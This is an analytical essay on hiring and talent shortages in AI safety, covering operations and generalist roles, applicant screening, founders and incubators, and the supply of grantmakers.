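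Counting how many leaders name a skill also favours jobs that every organisation has. Suppose 20 organisations each need one operations manager, and five of them also need ten machine learning researchers each. Operations gets 20 mentions and machine learning gets five, although the organisations need 50 researchers and only 20 operations managers.

Leaders' answers provide little evidence about supply. In a 2019 survey of people in the wider movement, 131 respondents (10.9%) had at least three years' experience in operations, more than in machine learning (103) or generalist research (76), which leaders also wanted. However, the operations experience may not have been the kind that employers valued. In the same survey, 23% said that difficulty getting an EA job was a significant barrier to becoming more involved.

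The survey questions about money come closest to measuring how much a hire adds. In 2024, leaders estimated that leaving a senior post empty would cost $1.45 million on average, and that hiring their second choice instead of their first would cost about $455,000. The second choice would therefore provide roughly two thirds of the first choice's value, and the proportion is about the same for junior posts. If this were true of operations jobs in AI safety, employers would usually have an acceptable second candidate, and the shortage would be milder than the reports of zero to five qualified applicants imply. But the answers cover all kinds of jobs, and a few very high ones pull up the averages.

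The older estimates are harder to use because it is unclear whether they account for the option of hiring someone else. 80,000 Hours wrote that leaders had allowed for this, while Rethink Priorities described the earlier figures as not adjusting for it. The 2017 question asked about a recent hire not being available "for you or anyone" to hire and did not mention a replacement, so some leaders may have imagined the job going unfilled and others the next-best candidate taking it.

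Few of the respondents had time to think hard about their answers. In 2017, some of them gave the reciprocal of the number they meant on one of the trickier questions. In 2024, respondents had 30 minutes, and two later commented that they had felt rushed. One of them was especially wary of the money figures.

A job can also be hard to fill because the employer has high standards or will not pay more. In 2017, when 80,000 Hours asked leaders how they might spend more money on attracting people, one guessed that 50% higher salaries would improve hiring by only about 10%. Another thought the difficulty was learning to trust people and training them, not a lack of people who could eventually do the work. Raising pay is also expensive for a small team that wants to treat its staff equally. 80,000 Hours calculated that if an organisation has to give ten equally paid staff a 10% rise to attract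 an eleventh, the new person costs about twice the old salary. The fact that an organisation has not raised pay is therefore not good evidence that it has no trouble hiring.

### How 2026 resembles 2018

In both periods, organisations that train or advise people announced a shortage, many people applied, and employers hired few of them. The argument against hiring outsiders is also similar. In 2018, 80,000 Hours wanted operations staff who shared the movement's values, cared about its goals, knew its ideas and had contacts in it. Employers now ask for mission alignment and context, which include most of the same qualities.

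They put more weight on context than 80,000 Hours did. Zurek, who organised an EA community before becoming an AI safety fieldbuilder, calls even that move "long and bumpy", partly because the field changes every week. Employers also ask for more experience. *Operations management* said that a smart, hardworking person could usually learn the specifics of the job fairly quickly, whereas many of today's complaints are about a lack of senior operators.

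The number of jobs has grown too. The 2017 survey covered 17 main organisations. If each had wanted two operations staff, one widely read article might have been enough to recruit all 34. 80,000 Hours' job board now lists roughly 200 operations posts a year in AI safety, so publicity alone is less likely to fill them. Funding has also grown. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that the main donors to organisations supporting the movement gave about $11 million a year, only around half of it available for those organisations. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team alone gave away more than ten times as much in 2025. Larger budgets let organisations create posts faster than new managers can gain experience.

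For these reasons, the present shortage may last longer than the earlier one, especially at the senior end. Leaders ranked management at or near the top in all four surveys, while operations rose from joint fifth to first and fell to sixth within two years. 80,000 Hours warned in 2018 that employers usually describe what they need over the next year or so, while someone building career skills should think about the next five to 20 years. A graduate who began two years of operations training when the article appeared would have finished after leaders had dropped operations to sixth.

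## What candidates report, and why hundreds apply while posts stay empty

The two job-seekers who had questioned employers about generalist roles published their first interviews in spring 2026 and then held 25 more. Eighteen were with experienced professionals who had tried seriously to enter AI safety, and seven were with leaders of organisations and people who match candidates with employers. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, government, law and health care. Thirteen of those interviewed said entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had attempted. Several were puzzled that people in the field say they need candidates like them and receive hundreds of applications for a post, yet leave some posts empty for months.

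### What the candidates went through

At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. One candidate for a post managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests (samples of the job's tasks) totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. This person would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior job in another industry. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who was not familiar with that work.

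Seven of the professionals felt they could not keep going. Five had started something of their own, such as a consultancy or a paid service, and three more were considering it. These numbers can't be read as a drop-out rate, because most of the 18 came forward after reading an article about how hard the field is to enter, which probably attracted frustrated people. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found work from those still looking.

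Other accounts from 2026 are similar. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of treating paid work as a web designer and developer "like a side project". Marais took a course, went to a conference and nearly finished two unpaid projects, one of them a complete redesign of an organisation's website. Career advisers had confirmed that the field needed these skills. By June, Marais had promising leads but no paid contract. In a comment on the post, Leonie W wrote that they had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for an operations role.

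Another commenter, Karen Maria Alston, had a career mentor who was leaving the field to earn money for their family. Alston asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty rather than those who could contribute most. Marais wondered whether some of that selection was appropriate, since AI safety jobs depend on a small pool of donors and are never very secure. That selection would still favor people with savings, who are not necessarily better at running a fellowship.

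Some people do get in. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* (Moukaddem, 2025) describes a self-funded year of moving into AI safety, during which Moukaddem recorded more than 170 actions. Moukaddem's earlier career included ten years as a school principal. About 40% of the effort went on applications and work tests, but the job came through a referral from someone with whom Moukaddem had hosted a conference meetup. The job was at Successif, which helps experienced professionals move into work on AI risk. Moukaddem warns that the account suffers from survivorship bias, since others may have done the same things and failed.

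Some candidates doubt that there is a shortage. DW11, a commenter on Marais's post, argued that if demand for generalists were really huge, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job, and compared the field to publishing. Cathy Bogaart, who has more than 20 years' experience in communications and has worked for AI safety organisations, had not seen the shortage either, and thought that would be good news if better people were filling the posts. Candidates are badly placed to judge this, because a rejection looks much the same to them whether the employer hired someone better or hired nobody.

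### Finding five people among 500

The simplest explanation for the empty posts is that most applicants can't do the work, and employers have some evidence for this. One recruiter spoke to applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs, and other interviewees found that many genuine candidates lacked practical ability when tested.

Other employers turn good people away. A commenter on *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler* (2026) reported that their AI safety organisation had a flood of qualified candidates in a recent hiring round and rejected some who were exceptionally talented and persistent. The organisation where people with impressive operations CVs did badly in work trials still found a strong candidate, whose CV looked less relevant but who set priorities well, worked thoroughly and showed independent judgement.

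A few suitable people can be very hard to find in a large pool of applicants. Suppose 500 people apply and five are suitable. A good first screen that passes 80% of the suitable applicants and only 5% of the rest will reject one suitable person and pass the other four, along with about 25 unsuitable people. Only about one in seven people at the next stage is then right for the job, and the employer will conclude that the pool is weak.

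This helps to explain why hiring takes so many stages. If a second screen is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about three suitable people and one unsuitable person remain. Further stages mostly remove suitable people. After eight such stages, an average of 0.84 of the original five suitable applicants remain, and there is a 40% chance that none is left to hire. In practice, someone who does well in one stage will often do well in the next, which reduces these losses, but candidates also withdraw from long processes.

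Most of the wasted time is the applicants'. The two job-seekers estimate that if 500 people each spend four hours applying, that takes 2,000 hours, of which only the successful candidate's four lead to a job. Even if 90% of the applications were AI-generated with almost no effort, the rest would take 200 hours, more than a month of full-time work, and later stages would add to that. The true figure may be higher, because five interviewees complained that employers underestimate how long their forms take. One candidate found several essay questions on forms that were supposed to take half an hour.

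Employers spend far less time on the first screen than candidates spend applying. Reported screening times range from 30 seconds to about five minutes per applicant, or between four and 42 hours for 500 people. When an employer adds an essay question, applicants therefore do most of the extra work.

AI-written applications make the screening problem worse. Applying takes less effort, so the number of applications is no longer a guide to how many people are seriously interested. Weak candidates also look better on paper. Hiring staff described CVs that matched the job description too precisely to be genuine. In the example above, 500 extra unsuitable applications would reduce the share of suitable people among those who pass from one in seven to about one in 13. Polished writing that let through 10% of unsuitable applicants instead of 5% would have the same effect, and both together would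 reduce the share to one in 26.

Employers may respond by distrusting any writing that seems to come from AI, which creates its own problems. When a communications executive with more than 20 years' experience joined the forum discussion about the generalist shortage, another commenter said their reply seemed AI-generated and advised them not to use AI in job applications. The executive explained that they had written down their own thoughts, then asked an AI tool to correct mistakes or make them clearer, because they found the forum extremely intimidating. Outsiders are probably more likely than insiders to want such help. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people who run fellowships are also usually sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except sometimes to reject the most obvious mismatches.

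### Commitment, competence and context

Many able applicants fail because they know too little about the field, according to *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025). The post describes a highly skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and could not understand why they were rejected in the first round. They told gergo "Oh, I get it now" after going to an effective altruism conference.

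The post's long list of useful context covers what each organisation does and why, the main ideas about catastrophic risk, and dozens of terms, books and people. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, wants less from candidates. They must take AI risk seriously and understand ideas such as fast AI development, but they don't need to know a phrase like "takeoff speed". An employer who tests for the phrase will reject some people who understand the idea.

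Some employers also seem to mistake familiarity with the community for mission alignment. Five people on the hiring side told the two job-seekers about questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, that were meant to assess values but in practice measured this familiarity. Committed newcomers do badly on such questions, and people who have learnt the vocabulary can do well without much commitment.

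Employers value alignment partly because it predicts who will stay. DW11, who works outside AI, understands their employer's product and the people involved, but doesn't think the product is very good and would probably leave for a better offer. Still, DW11 doubts that the risk of people leaving justifies the proof of alignment employers demand from web designers or HR managers, who are unlikely to leave to make AI more powerful.

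In the first round of interviews, employers disagreed about whether to put alignment or competence first. Those who favoured alignment argued that a new hire can learn context on the job, but a lack of real commitment is much harder to fix. Others favoured competence, arguing that anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects had already shown commitment, so testing for more of it would exclude good people. This second argument is weaker when people are losing jobs elsewhere, because an AI safety job may be the best one available to someone who has been laid off. The later interviewees pointed to recent upheaval in government, nonprofits and large technology companies.

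Neither group had compared how its hires turned out. For operations roles, both relied heavily on work tests, which measure skill directly and avoid the argument about values. But a test is useful only if it resembles the job, and one candidate reported a test that focused on a different skill from the one in the job description.

The biggest reason posts stay empty may be that employers require several qualities at once. Kairos and Constellation count an applicant as qualified only if they have alignment, context and general competence. If a fifth of applicants met each requirement, and the three were unrelated, only four of 500 applicants would meet all three. Without the context requirement, 20 would qualify. These numbers are invented and the requirements are surely related, but the example shows how one employer could find almost nobody suitable in a pool where another, which asks for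 less context, finds 20 people.

### Weeks or years

Whether an employer can reasonably hire someone without context depends on how quickly that person can acquire it. The outsider who learnt enough within weeks to manage an organisation's relations with outside institutions is an encouraging case. But that job relies unusually heavily on what an outsider already knows, such as how other institutions work, so the case is weaker evidence for jobs that involve choosing fellows or deciding what a course should teach.

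In a comment on the Kairos and Constellation post, a programme and people manager at a think tank covering dozens of subjects argued that a really good manager could learn enough about any field in two or three weeks. A co-author of the post replied that a programme manager in a small AI safety organisation makes strategic decisions every week, and that people who don't understand the field well tend to make the wrong ones. In the co-author's experience, learning enough to do core work can take months, and many people never manage it. The co-author accepted that larger organisations have more specialised roles that need less context.

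Another commenter objected that someone managing the development of a training course can hire an expert to write it, and needs to know about budgets, schedules and staff. That is true if the manager only has to deliver a course somebody else designed, but in a small organisation the same person may also have to decide whether the course is worth running.

Some experience supports the sceptics. On the LessWrong copy of *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an organiser of educational programmes wrote that their group had struggled with hires from outside because context turned out to matter a lot. The group had found many of its best people by watching which volunteers got things done. Zurek spent six months full time on a fellowship with a mentor and could not imagine becoming a fieldbuilder from outside AI safety without something similar.

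The time needed seems to rise with seniority. Tom Rowlands of Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, thought some senior jobs took much longer to prepare for than gergo had implied. A venture capitalist might have excellent grantmaking skills but would still need to learn the strengths and weaknesses of different approaches to reducing risk, and who else was funding them. Gergo lists operations among the roles where context matters less, and fieldbuilding, strategy and upper management among those where it matters more. So weeks may be enough for an event manager, but a head of programmes probably needs months, and even a year may be too short for some leadership jobs.

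Even three months of learning takes up only an eighth of a two-year stay, which is reasonable for someone with ten years of management experience. The more serious problem is that some people never learn enough, and employers can't easily identify them in advance.

### Experience that employers cannot read

Candidates often suspect that employers don't understand their backgrounds. One with about 15 years in senior digital product roles said that organisations could not find a use for those skills. Another, with ten years in product work, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience had heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound. This person pointed out that public health workers often have to act quickly on new problems with too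 little information.

Rejected candidates have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to a lack of ability, and most get too little feedback to know which is right. The employers' own admissions are better evidence. Three organisations told the two job-seekers that they struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field. Someone who matches candidates with employers had been asked to look for "taste, judgment, and unique online presence", none of which had a shared definition. In eight accounts, the people interviewing experienced candidates were still learning how to assess operations, communications or programme management.

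Khvostov, another commenter, distinguishes generalists from "legible generalists", whose past work employers can recognise as relevant. Khvostov thinks many strong people don't know how to turn their experience into proof, especially if they come from other countries or work in other languages. But one employer interviewed in the first round, who had more direct experience of hiring than the others, had found that a nonprofit background was the best sign in candidates for operations roles, because nonprofits also have to satisfy regulators and work around funding cycles.

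People often advise candidates to write in public. Marais doubted this was a good use of an operations specialist's time. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed and thought candidates should be advised to show success at whatever the job involves. That is easier for a web designer with a portfolio than for a chief of staff whose best work was confidential. Another commenter argued that if a hiring process rewards candidates for working out what an unfamiliar group wants to hear, it will favour communications specialists over equally good project managers.

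Employers may also overlook whole professions. Zurek wrote that there were close to no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety. When questioned by a commenter, Zurek explained that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common professional network and their job titles rarely mention fieldbuilding. Another commenter disagreed, noting that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is about 130 years old and has millions of members, and that tens of thousands of people do this kind of work in environmental, labour, religious and other movements. That is a reason to search harder, perhaps for titles such as "organiser" and "chapter director". It is unclear whether such people would do well in AI safety, and few organisations seem to have tried them.

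### Why employers rely on referrals

Referrals let employers avoid much of this difficulty. In the first round of interviews, four people said employers most often hire through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. Gergo guesses that 30 to 50% of paid roles are filled without an open round. Some go to volunteers or contractors who have already proved useful, and others to a few people whom colleagues recommend. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, estimates that over 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior hires are made without a public advert. Both figures are impressions, but Barnes sees more job adverts than almost anyone.

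If Barnes is even roughly right, the number of adverts greatly understates the demand for senior staff, and an experienced outsider who applies only to advertised posts will miss most of the suitable ones.

West's difficulty in writing a job advert shows why a well-meaning employer might still prefer referrals. West wanted highly skilled generalists but could not find wording that worked. "Senior" suggests years of experience rather than skill. Inviting anyone who can do a task to apply mostly tests their confidence, and asking for people who have already done it excludes those who could learn. Trusted friends can judge candidates by West's own standard, but if West relies on referrals from them, West will hire nobody from outside their circle.

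Referrals also reduce screening work. If colleagues suggest ten people and half are suitable, the employer has as many suitable candidates as in the pool of 500 and can interview everyone. This helps the employer but does little for the field if the new hire leaves a gap at another AI safety organisation.

### Preferring an empty post to a bad hire

Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Seven of the professionals described this caution and contrasted it with the field's willingness to take risks with grants. Gergo's partial explanation is that dismissing someone could damage an employer's reputation with funders, who pay attention to how organisations treat their staff. A commenter who had worked in financial and professional services said that employers there treat bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts open.

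Hiring now and waiting for a stronger candidate can both be sensible. Suppose an employer's best candidate has a 70% chance of working out. A good hire adds one unit of value a month, while a bad one does one unit of damage a month for six months and then leaves. Over two years, hiring now is worth 15 units on average, and waiting six months for someone with a 90% chance is worth 15.6. Over one year, hiring now is worth 6.6 units and waiting only 4.8. If a bad hire does three times as much damage, waiting is better over both periods.

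The example holds only if the better candidate turns up, which is far from certain. It also suggests that people who expect dangerous AI within a few years should hire faster than they seem to, unless they think a bad hire would be very damaging. One commenter on Marais's post proposed taking on someone reasonably good for three months instead of spending that time recruiting. Such a trial limits the damage from a mistake, though it suits people who can afford to leave a job for a temporary one.

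Barnes gave another reason for slow hiring in February 2026, replying to the question behind *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that a cause can need more people even though its organisations lack the managers to absorb them. The questioner answered that technology companies hired aggressively during the pandemic and trained people who were not perfect fits, as one would expect when demand is urgent. A lack of managers explains why organisations create few posts, but not why an advertised post for a manager stays empty, since filling it would ease the shortage.

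When no candidate has everything an employer wants, the employer usually has to choose between a committed junior and an experienced outsider. Gergo expects many employers to choose the junior, even for senior roles, because they don't want to argue about which risks matter with somebody older whose mind may be harder to change. Geoffrey Miller, replying to Gergo's post, called this ageism and said he had often met it in effective altruism. Patrick Gruban, who works at Successif and had just turned 50, said he hadn't met it and had found people receptive once he learnt how they communicate.

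The junior has to learn management from colleagues, and the outsider has to learn about AI safety. An organisation full of researchers who have never managed anyone can teach AI safety far more easily than management. If such organisations usually choose the junior, as gergo expects, they are choosing the candidate they are less able to train.

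## Founders, leaders and grantmakers

The best-known argument that AI safety has too few founders is Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025). Kidd, of MATS, is a founder and fieldbuilder himself and disclosed the conflict of interest. He also listed ChatGPT as a co-author and described the essay as hot takes with less support than he would like.

### Kidd's case for founders

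Kidd thinks status and pay steer capable people towards research. In AI safety, researchers often earn more than people who build organisations, and find it easier to get into the shared offices where funders spend time. Founders have much higher status in the technology industry. Kidd attributes the difference partly to the academics and programmers who started the movements that popularised AI safety, because they admired original research more than organising people. The people most worried about catastrophe also tend to be cautious and theoretical, which he thinks makes them less likely to start companies and seek investors.

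Kidd says funders added to the problem, sometimes by deliberately slowing the growth of young organisations. An influential 2022 memo argued that building a mass movement would dilute the field's quality. The leading AI companies, which apparently did not share this concern, went on to double or triple in size each year.

Kidd's main figures come from MATS, where applications from would-be mentors were growing 1.5-fold a year and the number of researchers it put to work was growing 1.25-fold. At those rates, mentor applications would grow about 5.1-fold over four years and working researchers 2.4-fold. A later version of *AI safety undervalues founders* puts the growth in mentor applications at 2.2-fold a year, or about 23-fold over four years. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growing 1.25-fold a year would make it only six times larger. Even the tenfold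 target requires 1.33-fold growth a year.

Kidd concludes that founders and training programmes are the main constraint. Growth in applications is weak evidence for this, because a programme that becomes better known attracts more applicants of every quality. MATS accepted 27% of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme. If most of those it rejected would have supervised fellows well, a new programme could recruit them. But then the field would have many more potential supervisors than employers suggested to MATS in late 2025.

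Commenters disagreed about status. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who studies the inner workings of AI models, thought that founders already had high status, at least once their organisation seemed to be doing well. A commenter who helps lead Redwood Research agreed with Kidd that people in AI safety undervalue work that multiplies the efforts of others, and wrote that this had made MATS less prestigious and so harder to hire for. Kidd, however, had told Haimes that he saw no sign that low status deterred qualified applicants for MATS's operations posts.

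### Whether fast growth lowers quality

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, was Kidd's main critic. He also wants more people to start organisations, but he thought Kidd's arguments were weak. If the aim is only to employ more people, he wrote, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other large organisations can hire plenty of them. He was not recommending this, since he thinks the growth of many of those organisations would be bad for the world. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more by starting a research group or training programme than by joining a large organisation. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much an average founder would add.

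Habryka also thought that fast growth would attract people who game the selection process. Kidd had argued that programmes could protect quality by keeping their standards high and rejecting more people. Habryka answered that people who think they deserve a place keep trying after a rejection. They work out what selectors look for and imitate it, which makes every sign of talent less reliable.

Kidd had felt little such pressure from rejected applicants, and said that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought that the typical MATS participant had obviously been getting worse and that half could not explain, at the end of the programme, why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed, pointing out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage), and that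 mentors' ratings and coding test scores had risen.

Habryka replied that the acceptance rate proved nothing, because his argument already assumed that a flood of people were trying to get in. Suppose 90 people apply to an early cohort and the programme accepts the 30 who are good. Three years later 2,100 people apply, of whom 60 are good and many others have learnt to look good. If the programme accepts 90 people, including all 60 good ones, its acceptance rate has fallen from 33% to 4.3%, but a third of its fellows are now weak. Kidd accepted that the figure was not a rebuttal on its own. The rate has since risen to 5.7% for the summer 2026 cohort. By Habryka's own reasoning, that counts slightly against him, though the two rates may not measure quite the same thing.

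The mentors' ratings are better evidence. Habryka suspected the ratings had risen because newer mentors mostly wanted skill in machine learning. Kidd largely agreed but considered this a good thing, and added that most of the technical mentors Habryka rates highly seem to think fellows can learn strategy on the job. So the two disagree at least as much about what MATS should select for as about whether it selects well.

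Simon Lermen, who took part in the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts, guessed that the quality of participants had fallen slightly. Fewer people impressed him in the later cohort, though the earlier one had more very incompetent people. He met some later participants who had seemingly never thought about the risk of catastrophe, but he believed most were very concerned about it. A commenter on Lermen's post suggested early cohorts were worse on average but more varied, and so produced more outstanding people.

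Recent cohorts could contain a smaller share of outstanding people even if the average fellow has clearly improved. Suppose early fellows averaged 0 on some scale of ability, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and recent ones average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of the early fellows would score above 3, compared with 0.6% of the recent ones, so a recent cohort would need to be nearly four times as large to contain as many outstanding people. The commenter admitted that the idea was mostly armchair reasoning.

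Growth can also weaken a field's shared knowledge. One of Kidd's critics argued that newcomers need time to absorb the field's knowledge before they pass it on, and that they learn much of it from able peers. If a field grows 1.25-fold a year and nobody leaves, a fifth of its people joined within the past year. At the growth rates needed to reach Kidd's targets, that share would be 25% to 44%. Whether that is too many depends on how long newcomers take to learn the field, and estimates from people who hire generalists range from weeks to years.

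### What a founder needs to know

Habryka's deeper objection was about who leads the new organisations. An AI safety nonprofit can keep raising money for work that does not help, whereas a company with a bad product eventually loses its customers. Habryka therefore wants founders who have developed their own view of what the field needs, and shown it by writing publicly or by working for a long time under someone who has. He blamed a lack of such understanding for failures in Open Philanthropy's community-building. He also thought the biggest problem at MATS was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher. Kidd replied that Open Philanthropy had employed several excellent researchers, whose work had informed its grants.

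Without that understanding, Habryka expected young founders to end up making training exercises for AI models and selling them to AI companies in the name of safety. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two.

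Another commenter worried that founders who care mainly about growth would follow whoever could pay for it, which in AI safety mostly means one funder and the AI companies. The commenter preferred "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing and build a team because they can't do it alone. A critic thought Kidd's advice to aspiring founders, such as circulating a pitch and applying to incubators, would produce a fifth company that tests AI models rather than one that fills a gap nobody else had noticed. Kidd replied that only three or four decent-sized groups did such tests, and that competition could be useful.

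Nanda generally recommends founding only after some experience in the field, because founders constantly make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong. He was happy for people without that experience to join a co-founder who has it, but struggled to think of a successful organisation where nobody had it. When someone asked about Apollo Research, Kidd described its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, as highly experienced. Another commenter pointed out that Akin's LinkedIn profile showed no earlier work in AI safety. The example suggests that an experienced operator can be a valuable early hire, but it doesn't show that an operator can found a research group alone.

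By the end of the discussion, Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations. He maintained that fieldbuilding, advocacy and product development groups need no research skill, and that their founders could learn on the job. But the good fieldbuilding founders he cited, including himself, had already learnt in earlier, smaller roles, running student groups or working at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

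Kidd wants more AI safety founders who take risks, but a commenter named Cleo thought they should be cautious. An investor who backs a hundred start-ups can lose only the money invested, so a few great successes pay for all the failures. An AI safety organisation can also do harm, and that harm has no such limit. Kidd thought it was hard for a start-up to make things much worse when so much of the economy is already pushing AI forward.

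Someone who helped MIRI with recruitment between 2018 and 2020 said their clearest effect on anyone was on a workshop participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, the participant left their job to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI.

### Founders and leaders so far

Most of the best-known founders are researchers. Kidd lists eight successful founders in research-heavy roles, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Beth Barnes of METR, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Nate Thomas, who has degrees in mathematics, physics and computer science, co-founded Redwood, ran it for two years and later became chief executive of Constellation (Redwood Research, *Nate Thomas*). MATS began as a side project of students connected to a Stanford group.

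This record is weaker evidence than it seems on whether founders need a research background. If nine in ten people who try to found an AI safety organisation are researchers, about nine in ten successful founders will be researchers even if research experience makes no difference. Funders may also have trusted researchers more. Settling the question would require a list of failed attempts with the founders' backgrounds, and nobody seems to have made one.

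No one has counted how many organisations began in training programmes, as Apollo did. A tenth of MATS alumni have founded something. Kidd says he did little to encourage them beyond giving a short talk in each programme and inviting interested people to chat, and he expects that most would have founded something anyway.

There is little evidence on how long organisations search for leaders. Constellation had an interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, in June 2026 and still had an interim chief executive at the beginning of December. Ross had been running the team that organises its events and meetings, and that team now has an interim director too. Six months with an interim leader does not show that good candidates are lacking, because the board may be taking its time.

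Other organisations filled senior posts in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive from October. Goebelbecker had spent two years on strategy at the British government's AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds, so the institute lost a leader to the foundation. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, recruited its chief operating officer, Josué Estrada, from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropic organisation. In June 2026 it made Phil Lau vice president of operations. Lau is a former Google executive who had most recently run operations at a design agency. Neither announcement mentions earlier work on AI safety.

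Constellation is one of the two organisations that call context essential for programme management, but it seems willing to hire people for that work who built their careers elsewhere. One of its research programme managers had spent seven years at Tesla, and one of that team's two leaders had managed software engineers, though they may have studied AI safety for a long time before joining. Constellation's directors of operations and business operations came from consulting, technology start-ups and a legal nonprofit, which fits the view that such posts are open to outsiders.

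### What incubators can and can't show

Incubators help people start organisations, usually with advice, contacts and office space. If an incubator could not fill its places, that would be good evidence of a shortage of founders.

Catalyze Impact set out to pair researchers with entrepreneurs and generalists. Its *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* describes a three-month program for up to 20 participants, with two months in London, planned for the first half of 2024. The pilot eventually ran that winter. *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* lists the resulting organizations, including one that tests whether AI systems stay safe over days or weeks of continuous work and one that runs fellowships for employees of the leading AI companies. The founders of a third, Wiser Human, have backgrounds that include risk management.

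Seldon Lab supports companies that work on AI security. Its first batch, which included Andon Labs, raised more than $10 million. It planned a second batch of 5 to 10 teams in San Francisco from January to April 2026, and six teams took part in the April demo day.

Halcyon Futures works with people who are already established in business, policy or academia. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that he helped launch more than 20 organisations in two years and later helped them raise over $300 million. Halcyon has also advised more than 100 people on moving into AI safety, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. It mentors at MATS too, and wants people with at least five years' experience in recruiting, human resources or similar work for its generalist projects there, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*.

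Constellation used to run an incubator open to people who had not yet chosen an idea, but its new Founders Residency accepts only those who have. Constellation now holds that people exploring ideas have plenty of support, and that the hard part is turning a plan into a functioning organisation. It offers desks, introductions and help with hiring, but no money, and it expects most teams to arrive with funding.

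| Incubator | Size | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact, pilot, winter 2024/25 | 11 organisations | Names and founders |
| Seldon Lab, second batch, early 2026 | 6 teams | First batch raised over $10 million |
| Halcyon Futures, first two years | More than 20 organisations | Over $300 million raised afterwards |
| Constellation Founders Residency, from January 2027 | 3 to 6 teams | Not yet started |

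None of the four seems to have published how many of its organisations survive. The totals also overlap, since Lucid Computing was in Seldon's first batch and Kidd counts it among the organisations that Halcyon helped to launch. Money raised measures investors' and donors' opinions of an organisation, and opinions within AI safety also differ. When Kidd named seven of Halcyon's organisations as reasons for optimism, Habryka was much more pessimistic about them and proposed a bet that a trusted panel would judge in five years.

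The incubators have not reported trouble finding founders. Seldon's six teams were within its planned range, and Kidd says Catalyze has received many applications from researchers. In May 2026 Zurek reviewed the published work on the subject and found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek guesses that a few tens of organisations start each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful have much impact. Zurek suspects the field could use more founders, but thinks it equally possible that there are enough founders and too little support. Incubators and funders usually want founders with some credibility, which people mostly earn through research programmes that filter out non-researchers.

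### Too few grantmakers or too few projects

Several funders say they have more money than people to give it away. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) made a low-confidence estimate, in 20 minutes, that there are 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. Hazell expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. Divided among 30 to 60 people, $1 billion is about $17 million to $33 million each.

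Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that seemed good enough to fund, because nobody had time to investigate them. lukeprog (2026) made the argument more strongly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* while recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, writing that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually stay in an account for another year.

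Delaying a grant wastes less value than never making it. If a year's delay reduces a project's value by a fifth, leaving $30 million unspent for a year wastes the equivalent of $6 million. That is still many times a grantmaker's salary, so the argument holds if good projects really are waiting for someone to assess them.

Scott Alexander, a writer who has worked part-time as a grantmaker for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that grants were so hard to assess. That fund hires people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could use an extra $10 million. lukeprog replied that such organisations might want money from other sources, fall below the funder's bar for further grants, or be waiting in a queue. Only a queue would clearly indicate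 a shortage of grantmakers.

Marcus Abramovitch calculated that if about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 people make grants, each grantmaker covers 28 people, or about three organisations of ten. That load seemed manageable to him, especially since many grants are renewals and the AI companies pay their own staff. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low, and that the ratio left out the most demanding part of the job, which is creating new projects. This means picking a gap, finding someone to found an organisation that would fill it, and helping them start.

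Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought that the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants, in which case extra grantmakers are useful only if they can create good projects. He had seen no evidence to justify confidence that they could. An earlier account by Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical research at Open Philanthropy, partly supports Scher. Favaloro wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back, but that he and his colleagues had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

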